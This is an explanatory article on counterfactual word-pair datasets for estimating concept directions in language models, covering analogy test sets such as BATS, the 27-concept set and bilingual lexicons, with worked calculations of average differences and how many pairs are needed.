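# Counterfactual word-pair datasets for estimating concept directions

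## Words as vectors and pairs that differ in one concept

A counterfactual word-pair dataset is a list of word pairs in which the two words of each pair ideally differ in only one concept. *King* and *queen* differ in gender, *album* and *albums* in grammatical number, and *house* and *maison* in language. Researchers use these datasets to study how a language model represents a concept. The model represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If *king* and *queen* differ only in gender, subtracting the vector for *king* from the vector for *queen* should give a vector that represents the change from male to female. Averaging the differences from many such pairs gives an estimate of the concept's direction in the model's vector space.

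A language model assigns vectors to tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) studied Meta's LLaMA-2 in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers. *King* and *queen* are single tokens, but *princess* splits into *prin* and *cess*, so the model has no single vector for it.

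### The word offset of 2013

Researchers were subtracting word vectors before today's models existed. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examines the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The network had learned to predict the next word from 320 million words of broadcast news, with no instruction in grammar or meaning. Its input weights contained one vector per word, and the paper reports that pairs of words in the same relation were separated by roughly the same offset. For example, *apple* minus *apples* was close to *car* minus *cars*, and *king* minus *man* plus *woman* was very near *queen*.

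They tested this observation with analogy questions. To answer "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", they computed *king* − *man* + *woman* and looked for the word whose vector had the greatest cosine similarity to the result. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) On 8,000 grammatical questions of this form, the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, with 62% on verbs but only 29% on nouns and 24% on adjectives. An older technique, latent semantic analysis, reached 16.5% overall at best, and guessing would be right a small fraction of 1% of the time.

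*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a faster way to produce such vectors. One of its two variants learns a word's vector by using the word to predict those near it. Word2vec produces static word embeddings, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both a river bank and a savings bank.

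For analogy questions such as *king* − *man* + *woman*, the word2vec researchers excluded the question's own words when searching for the nearest word, and most later studies did the same. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them. The nearest word was then the starting word (here *king*) in 93% of cases and the word in the position of *woman* in another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) ran the same check in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, and accuracy on the standard word2vec test questions fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The usual answer became "man is to king as woman is to king". For plurals, Linzen could get 70% right by ignoring the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of the singular noun.

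So a high score on analogy questions is partly evidence that related words lie close together, which is a much weaker finding than a shared offset. There may still be a shared offset, because the step from male to female could be consistent but too short to move *king* away from the words nearest to it. Testing this requires comparing the differences between paired words directly instead of looking up the nearest word.

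### Context vectors, unembedding vectors and log-odds

A present-day language model has two sets of vectors that matter here. Given a text x, say "Long live the", the model computes a context vector λ(x), which sums up the text so far just before the model predicts the next token. The context vector changes whenever the text changes. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y that it can output. This one stays fixed, like a static word embedding, but it belongs to the output side of the model. The two meet in the formula for the next token:

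P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The dot stands for the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A token gets a high probability when its unembedding vector has a large dot product with the context vector. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, the model divides each exponential by Z(x), the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary.

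Now compare two tokens after the same text. Their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, take three lines:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)]

= log [exp(λ(x)·γ(queen)) / Z(x)] − log [exp(λ(x)·γ(king)) / Z(x)]

= λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king) = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

In the ratio of the probabilities of *queen* and *king*, the normalising sum cancels, and with it the terms for every other token in the vocabulary. The log of the ratio is then the dot product of the context vector and the difference between the two unembedding vectors. If that product is 2, *queen* is about 7.4 times as likely as *king*; if it is 0, the two are equally likely. Subtracting word vectors is therefore relevant to a model's output because the difference, together with the context, determines the relative probability of the two words.

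The identity assumes nothing about concepts, so it holds for any two tokens, even *queen* and *carburettor* if both are tokens. It applies only at the last step of the computation, where the model turns its context vector into probabilities, and guarantees nothing about the vectors in earlier layers.

### The hypothesis and its three readings

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers using the phrase up to the end of 2023 and 447 new ones in 2025. Its meaning was unsettled from the start, with researchers using it in at least three senses. In a talk entitled *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) recalled wanting to know whether the hypothesis was true, but soon trying to find out what it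 meant instead.

In the subspace interpretation, which comes from the 2013 vector offset, the two words in every pair for a concept differ along the same line. For example, *queen* minus *king* is parallel to *woman* minus *man*.

Under the measurement reading, a concept is linear if a linear probe can predict it from the context vector. A linear probe is a classifier that converts a weighted sum of a vector's numbers into a probability, such as the probability that the next word will be French rather than English.

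On the intervention reading, a concept is linear if adding a suitable vector to the context vector changes that concept in the output without changing other concepts. For example, adding the right vector makes the model continue in French instead of English, with the same meaning.

There is no obvious reason why these must coincide. A probe might succeed by detecting something correlated with French, and adding the probe's vector to the context might then shift that correlate too.

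The hypothesis also does not hold for everything. Lee and colleagues list studies in which models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, feature and dataset. On that view, a list of word pairs can support or undermine the hypothesis for one concept at a time, but cannot establish it in general.

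### What counts as a concept and a pair

To connect the three readings, Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that can vary in isolation. For example, a writer can switch a text from French to English without changing its meaning, or make it about a woman instead of a man without changing its language. The definition does not require the concept to exist as a separate thing inside the model. Formally, a concept is a hidden variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the output word. They restrict W to two values, 0 and 1, and fix their order, writing male⇒female for the change from 0 to 1. The order determines the sign of the direction, so the vector for female⇒male points the opposite way.

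A counterfactual pair is a pair of outputs Y(0) and Y(1) that differ only in the value of the concept W. For male⇒female, (*man*, *woman*) and (*king*, *queen*) are examples. The definition assumes that the word alone determines the value of W, so *king* implies that W is 0. It extends to two concepts, as with *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*, which cover all four combinations of gender and language. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible.

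With these definitions the subspace reading becomes exact. A concept W has a direction γ̄ in the space of unembedding vectors if, for every one of its pairs,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄, with α > 0

The number α can differ from pair to pair. *Roi* and *reine* may lie further apart than *king* and *queen*, but they must lie apart in the same direction. Put this into the log-odds and the result is the theorem that links the subspace reading to measurement:

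log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = α λ(x)·γ̄

One vector γ̄ serves as a linear probe for every pair of the concept. For both *king* and *queen* and *roi* and *reine*, the sign of λ(x)·γ̄ determines which word is more likely, and α affects only how much more likely it is. The only uncertain part of this derivation is the premise that the differences share a direction, which the lists of pairs exist to test.

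Adding a vector v to the context vector changes the log-odds of a pair by v·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))). An intervention vector for gender should therefore have a positive dot product with the gender differences and a zero dot product with the differences for language, capitalisation and every other concept that can vary independently of gender.

### Why pairs and not labelled text

Training a linear probe on labeled text is easier than compiling word pairs. For example, researchers can run large amounts of French and English text through the model, label each context vector with its language and train the probe to tell the languages apart. This also works for features that no word pair expresses. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no counterpart in the way that *king* has *queen*.

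Labelled texts differ in more than their labels. If the French texts were disproportionately about men, to use Park and colleagues' example, a probe could use maleness to predict French, and its direction would then partly encode gender. Ideal pairs avoid this mistake because subtraction removes whatever the two words have in common. Even if every word in the list were male (*king* and *roi*, *brother* and *frère*), each difference would in principle reflect only the change of language, because gender is constant within each pair.

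A probe for French can draw on maleness even when it could recognise French perfectly without it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use such unneeded features even under the most favourable conditions. They assumed a representation in which the concept's own features are separate from all others and suffice for 100% accuracy. They also assumed a standard kind of training, which places the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If some other feature lines up with the label among those nearest examples, tilting the boundary towards that feature widens the gap, so training tilts it. In their illustration, a probe for gender is tilted because it also draws on profession. The tilt can't be detected from accuracy, which is 100% with or without it.

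*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that only co-occur with it. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that predict language learners' proficiency reached an average agreement score of 0.587 on texts similar to their training data, but 0.379 on texts from other sources. The paper attributes the drop to the probes' tendency to rely on language and topic.

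Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared matched and unmatched data directly, using whole questions instead of single words. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, they looked for the direction along which a model moves from answering a question to declining it. They computed one set of directions from datasets of unrelated origin and another from pairs built on a shared template, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Adding or subtracting the matched-pair directions changed the model's behaviour more, for all three causes of abstention they studied. The comparison may somewhat favour the matched pairs because the researchers built the test questions by the same method, though they didn't use those questions to compute the directions. The result still fits the argument that leftover differences between datasets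 become part of a direction and weaken it.

This holds for ideal pairs, but real vocabularies contain few of them. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe a clean change of gender after the words "He is my" as one that would move probability from *father* to *mother* and leave the probability of *friend* unchanged. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which uses the 27 concepts from Park, Choe and Veitch, stresses how hard it is to construct pairs that differ in a single concept. Park, Choe and Veitch expected the differences between paired words to align only approximately, so their more modest standard was that *queen* minus *king* should align with the gender direction better than the difference between two random words. Even this pair, their running example, can differ in rank as well as gender, because a queen is often the wife of a king and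 not a ruler.

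## Where the word pairs come from

Most of the word pairs in use come from analogy tests, which researchers built to evaluate word vectors. These tests only require pairs to share a relation, so one list can pair *blood* with *red* and *snow* with *white*. But *blood* and *red* differ in too many ways to be a counterfactual pair, so researchers looking for concept directions have used only some of the analogy lists. Where the tests had no suitable list, they took pairs from bilingual dictionaries or asked a language model to write them.

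### The analogy sets of 2013

The Microsoft set consists of the 8,000 grammatical questions on which Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested their network, and has no questions about meaning. The Google set, released with word2vec in the same year, covers both grammar and meaning. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, count nine grammatical and five semantic categories in it, each with 20 to 70 distinct pairs. It has fewer than a thousand pairs in total, which are combined in every possible way within each category to produce 19,544 questions. Only the pairs are useful for estimating a direction, because a question that combines *Athens*–*Greece* with *Oslo*–*Norway* adds no difference vector beyond those of the two pairs.

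The questions are also unevenly spread across categories. Two of the five semantic categories match capitals with countries, and together they make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. In an earlier study that Gladkova and colleagues cite, accuracy on single categories ranged from 10.53% to 99.41%, so an average over the set depends heavily on which categories are large. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) warns in *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, its page of published results, that the usual averages may overstate how well the vectors perform for this reason.

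Ambiguous words are a more serious problem for concept directions. The Google list of verb forms includes *walk*–*walks*, which is also a noun and its plural. Because the vector for *walks* represents both uses, the difference between the two words' vectors may mix the third-person verb ending with the noun plural.

### The Bigger Analogy Test Set

Gladkova and colleagues responded with the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, 2,000 pairs in all, and the relations fall into four types of ten:

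- Inflection changes a word's grammatical form, as in *student*–*students*, *strong*–*stronger* or *follow*–*followed*.
- Derivation makes a new word with a prefix or suffix, as in *able*–*unable* or *argue*–*argument*.
- Lexicographic relations are the kind a dictionary or thesaurus records: a whole and its part (*car*–*engine*), opposites (*clean*–*dirty*), synonyms (*sofa*–*couch*).
- Encyclopaedic relations depend on knowledge of the world, such as capitals, the colours of things and the sounds animals make. Male–female pairs like *actor*–*actress* are here too.

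For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues excluded every word, such as *walk*, that has more than one part of speech in WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings. They then kept the 50 remaining pairs that were most frequent in a corpus of five billion words.

They could not apply the same rule to the semantic relations. *Dog* and *cat* are also verbs in WordNet, so a list of animals with unambiguous names would consist mostly of rare words like *aardvark*. Instead, they left out only the clearest cases of ambiguity. The prophet Muhammad, for example, is missing from the list of people and their occupations because many people share his name. As a result, the grammatical half of BATS has fewer ambiguous words than the semantic half. If a grammatical concept has a more consistent direction than a semantic one, the choice of words may explain part of the difference.

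Much of the semantic material in BATS comes from older datasets. The capitals and the male–female pairs go back to the Google set of 2013, so a gender direction computed from BATS still relies partly on that selection. The colours go back to a 2012 colour dataset, and the lexicographic relations to a dataset from a 2012 research competition. Gladkova and colleagues rarely used a whole list, because the older lists contained rare or ambiguous words and were sometimes inconsistent; one put *jury*–*court* under the same relation as *sheep*–*flock*. They say in a footnote that they don't claim BATS is free of such errors.

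BATS also accepts several answers to some questions. For example, *mammal* and *canine* are both correct categories for *dog*. This is reasonable in a test, but it makes the relation harder to use for estimating directions, because *mammal* minus *dog* and *canine* minus *dog* are different vectors and the relation does not determine which to use. Singular–plural pairs rarely have this problem.

BATS, the new set, was much harder than the Google set. GloVe, which computes static word embeddings from counts of which words occur near each other, answered 80.4% of the Google questions correctly but only 28.5% of those in BATS. Another 2016 study, summarised in ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, breaks the GloVe score down by type: 59.9% for inflection, 31.5% for encyclopaedic relations, 10.9% for lexicographic relations and 10.2% for derivation. Even allowing for the weaknesses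 of analogy scores, static embeddings were plainly most regular for inflection, which later supplied the largest share of the pairs that researchers tried on language models.

### Analogy sets in other languages

Several groups have adapted these sets to other languages. For the University of Stuttgart's *Deep Semantic Analogies*, researchers translated English questions into German by hand and had three people check the resulting 18,552 questions. For *Swedish analogy 2.0*, Adewumi followed the Google format, used translation tools and proofread the output. The Swedish set has 20,638 questions, split almost evenly between grammar and meaning. BATS has Icelandic and Japanese versions, and its lexicographic relations are available in several other languages.

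The Stuttgart group had to drop the adjective-to-adverb relation because German uses the same form for both. For example, *schnell* means both *quick* and *quickly*. This also affects causal separability, because *quick*, *quickly* and their German equivalents make only three distinct words, not four like *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*.

### The 27-concept set and its sources

Park and colleagues compiled the set that most later work on language models refers to. It has 641 pairs for 27 concepts, and the number of pairs per concept varies greatly. The lists for ten concepts are below, with the source that the paper's appendix gives for each.

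| Concept | Example | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun ⇒ plural | *album*, *albums* | BATS | 63 |
| verb ⇒ past form | *accept*, *accepted* | BATS | 47 |
| English ⇒ French | *April*, *avril* | GPT-4 | 46 |
| lower ⇒ upper case | *always*, *Always* | GPT-4 | 34 |
| frequent ⇒ infrequent | *bad*, *terrible* | GPT-4 | 32 |
| thing ⇒ colour | *ant*, *black* | BATS | 21 |
| country ⇒ capital | *Austria*, *Vienna* | file of world capitals | 15 |
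| male ⇒ female | *actor*, *actress* | BATS | 11 |
| adjective ⇒ un- + adjective | *able*, *unable* | BATS | 5 |
| pronoun ⇒ possessive | *he*, *his* | GPT-4 | 4 |

The paper is inconsistent about where the pairs come from. Its main text credits 22 concepts to BATS and treats the other five (four language contrasts and frequent⇒infrequent) as additions. On a poster, Park and colleagues credited the pairs only to "a word analogy dataset". According to the appendix, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the pairs for eight concepts: the five additions plus small⇒big, lower⇒upper and pronoun⇒possessive. The country⇒capital pairs came from a file of world capitals from another project on vector arithmetic in language models. That leaves 18 concepts for BATS. BATS supplied 398 pairs, GPT-4 supplied 228 and the capitals file supplied 15.

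The categories in BATS support the appendix. None of its 40 relations links a pronoun to its possessive, and English has far too few pronouns to fill a list of 50 pairs. BATS also has no relation for capitalisation, and Gladkova and colleagues used a vocabulary that ignored case. The main text must therefore be wrong about at least these two concepts. BATS does list country capitals and gradable opposites, so the appendix is the only evidence about the source of the country⇒capital and small⇒big pairs. The 63 noun plurals exceed the 50 pairs in any single BATS relation, so Park and colleagues probably combined the regular plurals with those that change their spelling, like *wife*–*wives*.

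Most of the other BATS lists shrank because both words of a pair had to be single tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary. The set includes 11 of the 50 male–female pairs in BATS and 5 of the 50 adjective pairs with *un-*. Averages over the short lists are less reliable, since one badly chosen pair is a quarter of the evidence for pronoun⇒possessive but less than 2% for noun⇒plural.

The set is also mostly about grammar. Of the 398 pairs from BATS, 291 are inflections and 62 are derivations. The remaining 45 are about meaning and cover three concepts: male⇒female, thing⇒colour and thing⇒part. Only male⇒female clearly fits the definition of a concept. Replacing *bus* with *seats*, the paper's example for thing⇒part, would change the meaning of the rest of a text. Results for "27 concepts" are therefore well supported for word endings, but much less so for the meanings people usually have in mind when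 they ask what a model represents.

Nor are the 27 concepts all independent of one another. Six of them, with 200 pairs between them, connect the same four verb forms: the base form, the third person, the *-ing* form and the past form. For any one verb, the differences add up:

[γ(adds) − γ(add)] + [γ(added) − γ(adds)] = γ(added) − γ(add)

The step from *add* to *added* is the step from *add* to *adds* followed by the step from *adds* to *added*. Four verb forms allow only three independent steps, so the other three concepts would follow exactly from these if all six lists contained the same verbs. The lists differ, so the relation holds only roughly. If the tests succeed for all six verb concepts, that should still count as closer to three successes than six. The language pairs overlap in the same way, because French⇒German followed by German⇒Spanish amounts to French⇒Spanish.

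### Pairs written by language models

GPT-4 generated more than a third of the pairs, including all those for the language directions. The appendix includes neither the prompt nor any description of checks on the output. How much this matters depends on the concept. A model is unlikely to make a mistake when changing *always* to *Always*, and a reader can check *April* and *avril* in a dictionary.

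The frequent⇒infrequent pairs are less reliable. Gladkova and colleagues counted word frequencies when they picked their pairs, while this list relies on GPT-4 to identify the rarer synonym. In the example *bad*–*terrible*, the second word is also stronger, so a direction computed from pairs like this could reflect intensity as much as rarity. BATS lists synonyms that differ in intensity (*cry*–*scream*) separately from exact synonyms (*sofa*–*couch*).

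Testing one language model on pairs chosen by another is somewhat circular, because the two have learned from similar kinds of text. GPT-4 may tend to choose pairs whose words people use in closely parallel ways, which would make a shared direction look more consistent than it is across the whole vocabulary. People compiling lists from intuition may well do the same, so this is a reason to compare lists from different sources rather than to discard these.

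For *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues gave the model under study, Google's Gemma-3-4B, openings that a verb would normally follow, such as "I don't want to", and sampled tokens from its more probable continuations. They then had Anthropic's Claude identify the base form of each verb and generate the matching pairs for the third person, the *-ing* form, the past tense and the French translation, which produced more than 300 token pairs. Starting from the model's own predictions yields words it is likely to use, but the list covers little besides verbs.

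These pairs also do a different job. In the earlier work the pairs defined the direction. Here they serve to sort contexts and to measure results. The researchers ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model and looked for points where its three likeliest next tokens were all base forms, or all target forms, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. The direction is the average difference between the two groups of context vectors. To see whether adding the direction has changed the concept, they compute

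P(W = 1) = (probability of all target forms) / (probability of all base and target forms)

If *adds* and *builds* each have probability 0.3, *add* and *build* each have 0.1, and all other listed forms have zero, the fraction is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A verb missing from the list is left out of this fraction and counts as a neutral word, like *friend* in the gender example. If the intervention turned a missing verb into its third-person form, the measurement would wrongly record a side effect. Park and colleagues accept that some rare tokens may be missing but judge that this does not significantly undermine the results. That seems reasonable for the fraction, since rare tokens usually have little probability. For a parallel experiment with computer-generated images, they checked random samples by hand and found no errors, but they describe no such check of the verb pairs.

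### Bilingual dictionaries

Translation lists offer the largest supply of pairs, and a common source is word2word, a public collection of bilingual lexicons for 3,564 language pairs. In the 27-concept study, Park and colleagues computed language directions from GPT-4's pairs, then tested them using word2word. They took translations such as *house*–*maison* and sampled Wikipedia passages that stop just before one of the two words. There were 209 passages for the English words and 231 for the French, with similar numbers for the other three language contrasts. Using different sources for estimating and testing makes it somewhat less likely that a peculiarity of GPT-4's list will inflate the test results, although the most common words may well be in both sources.

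Park and colleagues accepted a translation only if each word was the other's top-ranked match in the lexicon. This is a sensible way to handle words with several translations. English *know* corresponds to both *savoir* and *connaître* in French, and at most one of them can pass. However, the rule cannot make the surviving words unambiguous, and it does not address a problem with the model's vocabulary. French *bas* ("low") and *est* ("east") are tokens in LLaMA-2, but the model also uses them as pieces of English words such as *basalt* and *estuary*. Each token has a single unembedding vector for all its uses, so a correct translation can still give a misleading difference vector. Park and colleagues found no way around this and say that it adds a lot of noise to their results.

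Names and shared words are a further weakness. *Berlin* is the same in English, French and German, and *casa* means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. If such a word is listed as its own translation, the two vectors are identical and their difference is zero, so the pair adds no information about the direction. Closely related languages share more words, so the problem is worst where a researcher might want to know how far the model keeps two languages apart.

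Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, extended the approach to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). The study covers all 28 pairs of these languages, along with three concepts unrelated to language, such as male⇒female. The translations for English, German, French and Spanish come from word2word, and those for the other four languages come from Google Translate.

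That mixture complicates comparisons between languages. Only six of the 28 contrasts are between two word2word languages, and the other 22 use Google Translate for at least one language. The pairs for Dutch and Swedish, for example, align less closely than those for English and French. Marinov and colleagues note that Dutch and Swedish are closely related, and models were probably trained on less text in them. But both lists come from Google Translate, so differences in list quality could also contribute. The lists also vary by model, because the researchers kept only words that were single tokens in the tested model's vocabulary.

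Marinov and colleagues call translations a "practical proxy" for pairs that differ in language alone. They argue that the results are too consistent across contrasts and models to come only from the choice of words. This consistency makes random errors an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against systematic errors because all three models received words from the same two sources.

### Later uses of the 27 concepts

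The 27-concept set has also been used to evaluate other methods. *Concept Component Analysis* presents a way to split a model's context vectors into separate features without specifying which concepts to look for. To test whether these features correspond to real concepts, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each of the 27 concepts on its counterfactual pairs as a reference, then measured how closely the features followed the classifiers' output. The average correlation was roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of the new technique and roughly 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, the established method for the same task.

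The comparison uses the word pairs as the standard of correctness, so their faults affect the scores. The classifier for pronoun⇒possessive was trained on at most four pairs, so a feature that captures the concept well could still score low because it disagrees with the classifier. The researchers describe their test data as 27 counterfactual pairs from BATS, but the original set has 641 pairs, and only about three fifths of them come from BATS. This description also omits that GPT-4 wrote all the language pairs.

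Some concepts, such as "animal", have no obvious opposite to pair with, because "not an animal" is not a second value in the way that plural is to singular. For these concepts, Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used WordNet data instead of word pairs to estimate a vector for the concept itself. They did this for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

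## How a direction is computed from the pairs

Turning a list of counterfactual pairs into a concept direction usually takes three steps. Subtract the first word's vector from the second word's vector in every pair, average the differences, and rescale the average so that its length is 1. Park and colleagues computed the directions of their 27 concepts this way. For a concept with n pairs, the average is

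γ̃ = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

where yᵢ(0) and yᵢ(1) are the two words of pair i. Dividing γ̃ by its length gives the concept direction γ̄. Park and colleagues measure that length with the causal inner product, which changes the scale of the result but not the way it points.

Three invented pairs in two dimensions are enough to do the calculation by hand:

| Pair | First vector | Second vector | Difference |
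|---|---|---|---|
| *king*, *queen* | (1, 9) | (5, 11) | (4, 2) |
| *man*, *woman* | (2, 1) | (7, 3) | (5, 2) |
| *actor*, *actress* | (6, 2) | (9, 7) | (3, 5) |

The differences add up to (12, 9), so their average is (4, 3). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). None of the three differences points exactly this way, but all come close, with cosines of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93. (These cosines are slightly too high as a measure of agreement, because each pair helped to determine the average.)

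Researchers do the same calculation with pairs of sentences or prompts, using vectors from inside the model. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes this as a common approach. Most experiments that compare the calculation with other methods use pairs of sentences or prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about word pairs.

### What the pairing contributes

The average of the differences is equal to the difference between two averages. If aᵢ is the first vector of pair i and bᵢ the second, then

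(1/n) Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) = (1/n) Σ bᵢ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ

In the example, the male words average (3, 4) and the female words average (7, 7). Subtracting the male average from the female average gives (4, 3) again. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) wrote their averaging method for analogies in this second form, as a difference of averages, in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*.

Re-pairing the same words therefore leaves the direction unchanged. Matching *king* with *woman*, *man* with *actress* and *actor* with *queen* gives the differences (6, −6), (7, 6) and (−1, 9), which still average (4, 3). A translation list with its French column in the wrong order would produce the same English⇒French direction as the correct list.

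Pairing still matters when someone compiles the list, because requiring a partner for every word keeps the two groups balanced. If *duchess* and *countess* were on the female side without *duke* and *count* on the male side, the female average would shift towards nobility, and so would the direction.

Pairing also makes it possible to measure how closely the pairs agree. The correct pairs in the example have an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction, compared with 0.55 for the shuffled pairs. Another measure is the average length of the differences divided by the length of their average. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way and rises as they diverge. It is 1.05 for the correct pairs and 1.78 for the shuffled ones.

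Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used both measures on 36 datasets of paired prompts. For each dataset, Braun averaged the pair differences to get a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. Steering vectors worked more reliably for datasets whose differences agreed more closely, and Braun could not have identified those datasets from the averages alone.

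### How many pairs are enough

A simple model shows how the estimate improves with more pairs. Let g be the true direction, with length 1, and suppose that every difference dᵢ also has length 1 and has cosine c with g. Each difference then splits into a part along g and a remainder perpendicular to it:

dᵢ = c g + √(1 − c²) rᵢ

Here rᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points somewhere different for each pair. The average of n differences is

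c g + √(1 − c²) × (1/n) Σ rᵢ

Averaging leaves the first part unchanged. If the remainders are independent and favour no direction, they largely cancel, and the squared length of their average is about 1/n. The squared length of the whole average is therefore about c² + (1 − c²)/n, and its cosine with the true direction is

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

The table applies this formula to the list lengths of three of Park and colleagues' concepts. The values of c are illustrations, not measurements.

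| Number of pairs | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 (pronoun⇒possessive) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 11 (male⇒female) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 63 (noun⇒plural) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With c = 0.3, the estimated direction is about 58 degrees from the true direction when computed from four pairs, about 44 degrees from 11 pairs and about 22 degrees from 63 pairs. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction would take 94 pairs.

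When the lists are short, these errors can also make two related concepts look almost perpendicular. If the errors in two estimated directions are unrelated, the cosine between the estimates is roughly the true cosine multiplied by the accuracy of each estimate. For example, if the true cosine between pronoun⇒possessive and male⇒female were 0.5, then with c = 0.3 the cosine between the estimates would be about 0.5 × 0.53 × 0.72, or 0.19.

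Under the model, all differences are equally long and equally well aligned, which is probably not quite true. The riskiest assumption is that the remainders are independent. If an unintended attribute changes in the same way in every pair, averaging more pairs does not remove it. The figures therefore estimate what a list of that length could achieve if its only errors were random.

c cannot be measured directly because the true direction is unknown, but under the same assumptions the differences of two pairs have an average cosine of c². For c = 0.3 that is 0.09, which is small but well above the absolute value of about 0.016 typical for two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. Single pairs can therefore agree only weakly even when they share a real direction.

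The agreement can be much stronger in simulations. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts. The differences for a single concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. They describe the alignment only as "nontrivial" for Park and colleagues' word pairs in LLaMA-2.

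The required number of pairs varies in measurements on paired texts. For each of 36 datasets, Braun computed a direction from 500 pairs of prompts, then recomputed it from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from all 500, and 150 pairs gave more than 0.95. The agreement is somewhat inflated because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs. Even allowing for this overlap, a c of only about 0.2 in the simple model would produce such figures.

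Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, avoided the overlap by splitting lists of matched sentences in half and comparing the directions from the two halves. He fitted their agreement with the formula 1/(1 + k/n), which the simple model also predicts, where k is larger when the pairs agree less. The median k was about 49 for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for a GPT-2 model, so Gemma would need roughly 15 times as many pairs for an equally stable direction. Extrapolating from the fitted curve, Henry projects that the concepts whose directions stabilize most slowly in Gemma, including deception, would need about 1,300 to 1,500 pairs. A separate pilot gave a higher k of 81.

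Henry recommends running this split-half check before using a new model. If the check fails, Henry advises adding pairs rather than concluding that the model represents the concept weakly. The check would be easy to run on word lists. If c were 0.3, the directions from two halves of the noun⇒plural list would have a cosine of about 0.75, compared with only 0.17 for the four pronoun pairs.

The length of the average is a poor guide to its quality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of steering for many behaviours, the average difference became shorter with more examples, but steering improved. The simple model predicts this shortening. With c = 0.3, the average's length falls from 0.56 at four pairs to 0.32 at 63, because the random remainders that made it longer cancel out.

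### One pair or many

The original analogy method took its offset from a single pair, so any peculiarity of the two words went straight into the answer. Drozd and colleagues give the example of *queen*, which is also the name of a band and so occurs in many contexts where *king* does not. They tested two alternatives on BATS, using 48 of the 50 pairs in each relation to answer questions about the other two. The first was the average difference. The second, which they call LRCos, trains a classifier to recognise the class of the answer, such as plural nouns, and multiplies its probability for each candidate word by the candidate's similarity to the starting word. The results for GloVe vectors were:

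| Type of relation | One pair | Average difference | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 59.9% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| Encyclopaedic | 31.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Lexicographic | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Derivation | 10.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |

Averaging over pairs worked better than using a single pair for every type of relation. The improvement was largest for encyclopaedic relations, where the words have more individual associations. In a separate test on Russian noun cases, with lists of up to a thousand pairs, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 pairs on average. Estimating the direction accurately may take more pairs, because a nearest-word search can find the right word with only a rough direction.

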